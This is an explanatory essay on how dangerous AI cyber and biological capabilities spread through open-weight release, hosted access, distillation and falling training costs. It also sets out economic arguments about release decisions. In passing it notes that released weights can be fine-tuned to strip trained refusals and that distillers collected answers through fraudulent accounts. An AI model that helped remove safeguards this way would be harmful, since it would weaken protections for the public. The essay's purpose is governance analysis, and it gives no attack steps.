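# How dangerous AI capabilities spread through open-weight and commercial release

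## Open weights, hosted access and the companies that supply them

Some AI models can help a person break into computer systems or work with dangerous microbes. These abilities appear first at a handful of companies and then spread to everyone else, mostly through ordinary business. Companies sell access to their models or publish them for anyone to download, and individuals choose what to download, modify and resell. No state directs the whole process. How fast these abilities spread, and who could slow that spread, depends largely on whether users receive the model itself or only its answers.

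### What a developer hands over

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers set the weights through training. They feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and software adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does, for example to teach it to refuse harmful requests.

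A trained model is a set of computer files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help, but the hardware needed varies a great deal between models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because it picks 16 out of 896 sub-networks each time. This reduces calculation but saves very little memory, because the next token may need different sub-networks and so all of them have to stay loaded. Eight AI chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, a size that Nvidia sells, would hold the model with some memory left over to run it, though Moonshot recommends 64 or more. By contrast,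 OpenAI designed its small open model gpt-oss-20b for machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, which includes good laptops.

There are several degrees of release between keeping a model's files secret and publishing them. A company can reserve a model for its own staff, in which case outsiders may not know that it exists. It can also sell access to vetted customers. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Mythos is the same model as Fable, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. (A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters, account checks or monitoring.) The two cost the same, but Mythos is available only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to business customers of one security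 product.

Fable 5.2 is an example of public hosted access. The model runs on a supplier's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through that interface without giving them the weights. Models offered in any of these ways are closed models, because the weights stay with the developer or its partners.

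An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026), for example, grants permission to "any person", free of charge. Companies often call such models open source, but the standard definition of open source AI also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the required account. NVIDIA's technical card for K3 lists the training data as undisclosed. Some models are fully open, such as one that Mozilla mentions from a Swiss public consortium, which released the weights, data and training code together. Having the data and code helps researchers a great deal, but it probably adds little for someone bent on misuse, since the expensive part of the work, training the model, is already done.

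### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to materially help someone cause large-scale harm, mainly through cyber or biological attacks. For example, a model might find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write the code to exploit it. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A model might also guide a novice through problems in a biology laboratory that would otherwise require an expert at their side. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

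Both abilities have legitimate uses. A company's defenders look for the same flaws as its attackers, and vaccine researchers also need laboratory advice. The two abilities differ in how much work remains after the model answers. Exploit code runs on a computer, whereas a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and people to do the physical work. Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to judge how much these barriers still hold people back.

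General ability is also a poor guide to dangerous ability. K3 scored close to the frontier (the most capable models of the day) on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that its cyber capabilities were far behind in an independent British test. To judge a release, researchers instead look at uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to do a task, and marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, the web and other tools.

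### The chain of suppliers

If an open-weight model is useful for finding software flaws, that ability passes through several suppliers before it reaches a user. A model hub is a site that stores and distributes weights; Hugging Face is the best known. An inference host is a company that runs models, often other developers' open-weight models, and sells access to them.

| Supplier | What it can see | What it can stop |
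|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its direct buyers, seldom what they run | Further sales |
| Cloud company | The customer's account, payments and amount of computing; ordinarily not the content | The rental |
| Developer | Accounts, requests and answers on its own service; nothing on downloaded copies | Its own service, and publication before it happens |
| Model hub | Uploads, uploaders' accounts, download counts | Its own listing of a model |
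| Inference host | Requests and answers on its machines, if it keeps records | An account, a kind of request, a whole model |
| Reseller | Its own customers and what they send | Service to those customers |
| User with a private copy | Everything | Only their own use |

Moonshot took K3 from hosted access to open weights in eleven days. On 16 July it announced on the Kimi site that the model was available through its own apps and API, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until the release, Moonshot could monitor how customers used K3 and cut any of them off. Since putting the weights on Hugging Face, it has seen only the traffic of people who still use its service.

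Hugging Face can remove a listing, but it can hardly examine every model closely. Its hub holds more than three million public models by the company's own count, as reported in *Open source*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI.

Inference hosts are better placed to notice misuse. According to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, cloud providers and larger companies will probably be the first to offer K3 at scale, because few others have the machines. As long as the strongest open-weight models are this big, most people will use them through a company that could monitor their use. But each company decides whether to do so, and customers who find one host too strict can look for a laxer one.

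Moonshot keeps some legal control over the companies that host K3. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. The licence exempts the "mere relaying of requests" to models that someone else hosts, which covers many resellers. Reselling also tends to obscure who is using a model. The host may see only one large account shared by thousands of unknown users, while the reseller deals with those users but has no control over the model.

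A single company can occupy several stages of the supply chain. Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, reports that Amazon runs the model in its own cloud on its own Trainium3 chips and also offers the weights on Hugging Face. The licence makes every user subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy. Amazon can enforce that policy in its cloud by cutting off a user's access, but it would have to discover a breach and then go to court to enforce the policy against someone with a private copy.

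Supplier-side regulation applies to the companies in this chain, or to those who sell them inputs, rather than to users. A control point is a stage with few enough suppliers for a rule to be enforceable. Advanced chipmaking looks like one because very few firms can do it, but reselling does not, since it requires only an account and a website.

### When a developer discovers misuse

A developer that finds a customer using its hosted model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can close the account within the hour. It can also search its records for other accounts making similar requests, add a filter that applies to every customer at once and, in a serious case, withdraw the model. The customer can still come back under another name, and Bengio and colleagues note that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. But each new attempt goes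 through the developer's computers, so the developer has another chance to catch it.

Misuse of a model with public weights would probably be discovered later than misuse of a hosted one, and by a victim or a security firm, because the developer can't monitor private copies. The developer also has no account to close, and its filters don't cover those copies because they run on its own servers. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that when the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, it warned that teams running the model themselves must build their own protections.

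A model's released weights include its trained refusals. Mistral claims that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three standard tests, which it says is the highest rate among open models. That figure applies to the model as released, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune it further to undo the refusals. Bengio and colleagues judge this much easier than removing a closed model's safeguards.

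The developer can still publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch. It can also ask hubs to delete the old one. Bengio and colleagues consider deletion a significant barrier for casual users, but it does not stop a motivated person who has kept a copy or finds one elsewhere. CFG's 2025 think-tank report *Beyond the binary* describes open-weight models as having "no undo button".

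Many users choose open-weight models because the supplier cannot control the copies they hold. It cannot withdraw the model, read the data they put through it or stop them adapting it to a small language that no company serves. Outside researchers can also study the model closely and may find flaws that its developer missed. A developer cannot offer these benefits and still be able to recall the model in an emergency, because they depend on other people holding copies of the weights that the developer cannot take back.

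### Three ways of spread

Dangerous capabilities reach new people through the market in three ways. Some developers publish a model's weights. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Individuals also alter models they have obtained and pass them on, for example by downloading a model, removing its refusals and selling access to the result. CFG cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it.

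Model weights can also spread through theft, against the developer's will. Stolen frontier weights could be worse than an open release, because they would come from the most capable models and without the precautions a developer can take before publishing. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. State programmes, in which a government builds or commissions models for its own use, also fall outside the market, and licence conditions are unlikely to deter spy agencies or weapons ministries.

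Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without transferring its weights. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make K3, and Digital Trends noted at the time of the release that Moonshot had not publicly responded. According to The Indian Express, US officials distinguish legitimate distillation from large-scale extraction, which they regard as theft of intellectual property. Whatever its legal status, distillation belongs with commercial sale as a route of spread, because the copier works from the hosted model's answers.

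### Landmark releases

- February to November 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, and at first published only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. The delay gave outsiders time to look for harm before the irreversible step.
- February and March 2023: Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model stayed in circulation.
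- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks. It drew wide attention to the lag, the time between a closed model's first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model's reaching it. Bengio and colleagues later put the lag at less than a year.
- August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2. It had fine-tuned versions for harmful purposes itself, and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability.
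- July 2026: Moonshot published Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion weights the largest open-weight model up to then. The company conceded that K3 still trailed the best closed models overall.
- December 2026: Amazon published Ergo. For those who would rather not run it themselves, Amazon charges $1 per million tokens of input and $3 per million of output. Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2 are $8 and $40.

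## How falling costs spread a capability after its first appearance

Training an AI model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A capability that only the richest companies can afford today should therefore come within reach of smaller companies, and eventually of individuals, even if nobody publishes or steals a model. Publishing the weights, or copying the capability from a hosted model's answers, can make the wait much shorter.

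### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz and colleagues describe the process with a small economic model. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute, meaning the calculations that go into training. Hardware price-performance, *H*, determines how many calculations the money buys, so the compute budget is *b* = *H*(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, determines how well a model performs after that many calculations, so performance is *p* = *A*(*b*). Together these give

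*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)) = *C*(*i*)

where *C* is compute efficiency, the relationship between money spent and performance gained. Both *H* and *A* improve over time, so *C*₂₀₂₇(*i*) > *C*₂₀₂₆(*i*) for any budget. Between 2006 and 2021 the price-performance of chips for machine learning doubled about every two years. Better algorithms for image recognition halved the compute needed about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The authors assume throughout that developers have enough training data.

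As compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and the largest spenders benefit from this as much as anyone.

A hypothetical example shows how the effects combine. A large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and a capability appears once a model's performance passes a threshold. At first none of them can reach the threshold. As efficiency improves, the large developer passes it, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large developer is well beyond the threshold and may have found other capabilities that the individual can't yet afford.

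The example relies on three simplifications: budgets stay constant, everyone shares the same efficiency gains, and people can use only the models they train themselves. The first two probably understate the leaders' advantage. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. It also published the design of GPT-2 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, so competitors could not simply adopt its improvements. The third understates what everyone else can do, since people can buy access to a leader's model or download its weights.

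### Why the leaders meet dangers first

If dangerous capabilities require high performance, the largest spenders should usually encounter them first. The best models have kept improving. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that the top score on its index of general capability has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Models without such reasoning advanced by 6 points a year. Higher spending and better methods both contributed to these gains, so the index can't isolate the performance effect.

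Pilz and colleagues conclude that leading developers have a particular responsibility to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share what they learn with governments and be cautious about publishing weights. Others can prepare in the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its wider spread. Governments could tighten controls on laboratory supplies, for example, and software companies could use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that commercial incentives will always lead developers to do this work, so they want governments to scrutinise how the developers test.

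Relying on the leading developers has some problems. A developer can miss a capability that only becomes apparent after the public has the model. Some dangerous capabilities also may not need a large model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and a small laboratory could be the first to build a specialised biological model of that kind.

A stronger model also isn't always a good defence against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse one. In such cases, having the stronger model gives little protection, and the number of people with access to the weaker model matters much more.

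### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. If the cost of reproducing the capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, that cost reaches $1 million after log(100)/log(*r*) years. This takes about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold each year and about 2.6 years if it falls sixfold.

| Years after first appearance | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
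|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $13,000 |

Leading developers would also keep advancing as costs fell. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5 times a year over the past decade. If a developer's spending grew at that rate from $100 million while costs fell threefold each year, it would be spending about $4.7 billion by the time the original capability cost $1 million. That would pay for a new model trained with the equivalent of some 4,700 of the original training runs. The leading developer's progress would not stop the original capability from spreading to developers with smaller budgets.

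*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper puts 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then compares models within families that a company trained in the same way but with different amounts of compute, which shows how much capability extra compute adds. It uses that relationship to convert the progress of later models into compute saved.

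The range around that estimate runs from 1 to 50. Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and they imply annual gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times. At the top of the range, better algorithms would cut the cost of the $100 million model to $1 million in about 14 months, and at the bottom they would never cut it at all. Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of two to six times a year. None of these figures includes cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, which would turn a sixfold annual gain from algorithms into a ninefold fall in cost.

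Small developers may also not get the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If that is generally true, a developer with $1 million will see slower progress than the headline rates suggest. Ho and colleagues assume that gains are the same at every scale, but acknowledge that they lacked the data to check.

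### What it costs to use a finished model

Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody else has to pay for the training. The individual in the three-actor example gets the capability as soon as the large developer releases it, and pays only to run the model. Users who buy hosted access also avoid the cost of training a model themselves.

Running a published model can be very cheap. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) records that inference hosts charged between 17 and 60 cents per million output tokens (roughly 750,000 words) for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But size is only a rough guide to price. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, also open-weight, had a list price of $1.56 per million output tokens in September 2026, according to *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026).

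Estimates of how fast these prices are falling vary widely, mainly because researchers measure different things. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. But the median can fall simply because companies start selling more small models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts for the capability of the models on sale and finds that prices fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu's adjusted index did not fall between January and July 2026.

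Other researchers track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a particular score. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites one such estimate, that prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. This is much faster than Zhu's rate because it follows only the cheapest model that reaches the score rather than the whole market.

None of these figures gives the cost of completing a task, which also depends on how many tokens the task takes. An AI agent working on software rereads its earlier work at every step, so most of its tokens are input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) priced coding tasks at Kimi K3's list rates and found that output was under 4% of the tokens but at least half the bill. A model that thinks for longer can cost more per task even as its price per token falls.

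In September 2026 Epoch AI announced that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. Zhu describes an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, with the same rate, that tracks the cost of completing tasks across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's own data do not establish any decline in cost per task after adjusting for quality. However, Zhu used token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026, had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, and accepts that these data cannot test Epoch's result. The rapid fall is therefore a single estimate that has not yet been independently confirmed.

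### Which costs matter to an attacker

An attacker will presumably choose the cheapest model that can do the job, so Epoch's cost per task is more relevant than Zhu's average price per token. Cost per task can vary widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) used list prices from October 2026 to calculate that a basic data-analysis agent cost $8.46 per task on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 5.5 cents on a model from the Chinese GLM family. The cheaper run isn't necessarily as good, and prices for data analysis may not carry over to hacking.

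Long tasks will remain more expensive than short ones. Epoch AI argues that harder tasks often need more steps whatever the model, so a long intrusion into a company's network could use a lot of tokens. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes rising bills mostly to models taking on longer tasks. But it estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks of a length that they complete half the time. If the ratio is similar for cyberattacks, running costs will deter few attackers who could otherwise afford to hire people.

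Computing is probably a small part of the cost of a biological attack compared with materials, equipment and laboratory work, so a tenfold fall in token prices would barely change the total. Better advice might still raise the chance of success.

As training becomes more efficient and therefore cheaper, more companies can build a model with a given dangerous capability, and any one of them could publish it. Attackers benefit mostly from those releases, because hardly any criminal group will train a large model of its own when it can download one.

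### Frontier performance on a home computer

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best performance available 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on a combined index of intelligence tests in July 2025, against 52 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. When someone runs a model on their own machine, no hosting company has a record of its use.

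Epoch's data end in August 2025, before today's largest open-weight models appeared. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. A model that matches o1 on exam questions may not match it at giving biology laboratory advice, which Epoch did not test.

Small models keep improving, but large ones remain hard to run. The RTX 5090, the graphics card in Epoch's example, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take 49 cards, costing around $120,000 in total. The usual way to fit a model onto a smaller machine is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, but K3's released weights already use very few bits each. An owner could keep most of the model on a disk and load parts as needed, but the model would run extremely slowly.

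Someone who wants K3's abilities at home will therefore probably have to wait for a smaller model that has them. If Epoch's trend continues, such a model could appear within about a year of frontier models first reaching that level.

### Distillation

Distillation saves compute as well as money. To teach a model to reason, developers commonly have it attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This uses a lot of compute on attempts that fail. A developer using distillation instead sends problems to a model that can already solve them, collects the worked answers and fine-tunes another model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from, but many open-weight ones are available.

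Distillation can produce large gains. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 47% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Four months later, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size that it had trained on answers from its much larger R1, and this model scored 62%. A group from Stanford and other institutions got nearly 60% with s1-32B, which it made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on just 1,000 worked examples from a Google model. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress excludes distilled models, because a student's training compute omits the compute used to train its teacher.

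Someone who distills a hosted model gets no useful examples on subjects where the model refuses to answer, a limitation that does not apply to downloading weights. General skill at reasoning or programming should therefore transfer much more easily than detailed advice about pathogens. The limitation offers less protection against the spread of cyber capabilities, since much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill.

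US laboratories say that competitors have distilled their models on a large scale. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer.

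When DeepSeek published its work on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, it denied that the model had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, and so might have learned from them indirectly.

Anthropic's account records are good evidence that someone collected answers in bulk, but outsiders cannot inspect them or check who was behind the accounts. Nobody can tell from the records how much a competitor's model gained, either. The Chinese companies have capable researchers and might have produced similar models a few months later without copying. Even if copying saved them only those few months, it would still matter for the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a few months is a large part of the lead that closed developers have.

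### Small, hidden, augmented and decentralised models

Pilz and colleagues focus on the cost of compute. In his Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that capabilities could also spread in ways that regulators watching large data centres would miss. He describes four pathways besides open-weight release: small models, hidden models, augmented models and decentralised computing.

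Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year, which is within the range of later estimates. People now run small, quantised models on ordinary computers with free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. Gomes points to the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with instructions and compressed versions for local use. But Kembery was only half right about the move towards small models, since the strongest open-weight models have also become much larger.

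Augmentation improves an existing model through better prompts, software tools or fine-tuning. Kembery cites a 2023 study in which such techniques gave improvements equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. The distilled Qwen models are a later example. This matters a lot for open-weight releases because a developer can only test a model with the techniques available at the time. Two years later, someone may find a way to make the same weights more dangerous, and no one will be able to withdraw them.

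The number of hidden models is harder to estimate. Kembery divides them into models too small for reporting rules to cover, models that developers should have reported but didn't, and models from outside a regulator's jurisdiction. The first group certainly exists. Gomes notes that models people can run locally may fall below 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Companies also test models under false names, as OpenAI did when it put GPT-4o on a public leaderboard before announcing it. Neither practice shows that anyone has secretly built a dangerous model, though there would be little evidence if someone had built one and kept it secret.

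Decentralised training, in which many scattered computers share the work, has advanced the least. In 2024 Akash, a marketplace for spare computing power, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while Kembery estimated that a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Later that year the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents, showing that the method could work at a modest scale. Frontier training runs need far more chips exchanging data quickly, which is very difficult over the slow connections between distant machines. There is also little need for decentralised training while companies with large data centres keep publishing their models.

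## Why separate release decisions can add up to a shared risk

A company that publishes a model's weights decides for everyone else too, because nobody can take the weights back. Even a careful, well-intentioned company can leave the public worse off. It earns the profit, while other people suffer most of any harm. It may also be the most optimistic of several developers that faced the same choice. And it can often point to a similar model that is already public, which makes its own release look harmless.

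### Who pays for the harm

Economists use the term negative externality for a cost that an activity imposes on people who had no say in it, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the idea to model releases. A laboratory's payoff is

*U* = π − χ*J*

where π is the profit from a release, *J* is the expected harm (with later harm counting for less) and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. Someone deciding for society as a whole would count all of the harm, and everyone's benefits rather than just the profit.

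In an invented example, publishing a model would earn a company $50 million, mostly through publicity and paid support. The benefits to everyone, including the company, would total $150 million. The expected harm would be $400 million, of which the company would bear 5%, or $20 million. The company would therefore gain $30 million by publishing, while society as a whole would lose $250 million.

With the same benefits, society would gain from the release only if the expected harm were below $150 million, while the company would gain if it were below $1 billion. At an expected harm of $400 million, the company would lose money by publishing only if it bore more than 12.5% of the harm.

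A share as low as 5% is plausible. Suppose the $400 million represents a 1% chance of a $40 billion disaster, and the company is worth $2 billion. Even if a court took everything the company owned, that would cover only 5% of the damage. The real share could be lower, since victims would have to find out which model the attacker used and persuade a court to hold its developer responsible. Concern for its reputation might make the company more careful than liability alone would, but Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, doubted that self-regulation would be enough and called for government intervention.

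The weak point of the example is the assumed $400 million in expected harm. Nobody has a reliable figure for a real release, and if the expected harm were $40 million instead, the company's decision would benefit society by $110 million.

Companies can also publish too little, because they ignore benefits to others as well as harm. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) gives a formal proof that companies restrict access to their models more than is best for society. Tighter restriction raises prices and reduces useful spillovers, such as products that others build on a model, and neither loss appears in the company's accounts. The proof allows for harmful spillovers, but assumes that restriction reduces the useful ones more. That assumption seems reasonable for most models, but people disagree about whether it holds for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

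### When the most optimistic developer decides

Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would not prevent honest mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take some action alone, and each wants only what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of the action, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, a member acts wrongly whenever the error is large enough to make the estimate positive. Call the chance of this *p*. With *N* members judging independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

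*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose ten developers have equivalent models that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty developers it is 64%. Bostrom and colleagues call this effect the unilateralist's curse. It gets worse as training gets cheaper and more companies can build a given model, even if each company remains as careful as before.

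The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Commercial pressure would make the curse worse, although the curse can occur without greed or bias. If the prospect of profit raised each developer's chance of a wrong release from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one wrong release among ten developers would rise to 65%.

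The 40% figure assumes that the developers judge independently. In reality they read the same research and run many of the same tests, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows how this changes the chance that a harmful release goes ahead under three decision rules, when each of the ten developers has a 5% chance of error. In the middle column, half the variance in each developer's error comes from a source common to all ten. The calculation treats errors as normally distributed.

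| Decision rule | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer can publish alone | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | Under 0.001% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Developers average their estimates and decide together | Under 0.001% | 1.3% | 5% |

When developers think alike, one of them is less likely to be unusually optimistic, so letting each decide alone is less risky. But voting and pooling also become less useful. If ten developers all rely on one test that misses a dangerous capability, they will all vote for release. A tester who uses different methods would therefore reduce the risk more than an eleventh developer who repeats the same test.

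Sharing results has its own problems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the information itself may be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen would be an example. Well-informed people may also still disagree, and competing companies have commercial reasons to keep their results private.

A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone by reassessing its own favourable estimate on the assumption that everyone else reached a less favourable one. In one worked example, the true values and the errors in the estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but if two people are able to act, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four are, only on one above 1.

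Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule, which is to act only if a majority of those able to act would probably agree. A developer trying to follow it might check whether its rivals have published similar models. But companies often withhold models to make money from them, so a rival's closed model is poor evidence that the rival considers it dangerous.

Rules that let any one party block a release create the opposite error. Suppose a model would do more good than harm, and ten separate bodies must all approve it. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks the release. The same can happen in the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A majority rule gives some protection against both errors. With ten voters and six votes needed, it takes six mistaken voters to release a harmful model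 and five to block a useful one.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, adds the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and others, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says the harms there are already widely understood. The harms from open-weight models are less well understood, since developers and researchers disagree about how much the models would help an attacker.

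Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. A chemist who proposes a doubtful malaria drug does little harm, because years of trials will follow and someone will probably notice the side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Offering hosted access before publishing a model's weights can work a little like a drug trial, but once the weights are published, no one can halt the release.

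In practice, developers also reach a capability at different times, so later ones can see what happened after an earlier release. That evidence helps them judge common, visible harms such as fraud. It helps very little with a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening, because a harmless first year would be expected whether or not the risk was real.

### When an equivalent model is already public

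Suppose ten developers have models that are equally useful to an attacker, who needs only one of them. If nine developers publish their weights, the tenth can truthfully say that releasing its own would add nothing to the danger. Each of the other nine could say the same, given what the rest have done. But if all ten had kept their weights private, the attacker would have had none of the models.

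A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what is already available. If ten developers each release a model with the same dangerous capability, each release has a marginal risk of zero once the other nine are public. The marginal risks then add up to zero, even though the releases together make the harm possible. Marginal risk is the right measure for a developer that can't influence the others, but it is misleading for a government or an industry group that could influence all ten.

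The first developer to publish a dangerous capability cannot say that it was already available, but it may argue that a rival would have published within a few months anyway. If so, the developer is responsible for making the capability available a few months early. Defenders could have used that time to repair software, so the argument excuses only part of the harm. The argument also relies on a prediction that developers can make come true, if each publishes because it expects the others to.

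Whether an existing model is a real substitute also depends on who wants it. Commey models how quickly different groups find an alternative when a developer withholds a model. If a group finds one at a rate of λ per year, the extra capability that immediate release gives it after *t* years is

*q* × *e*^(−λ*t*)

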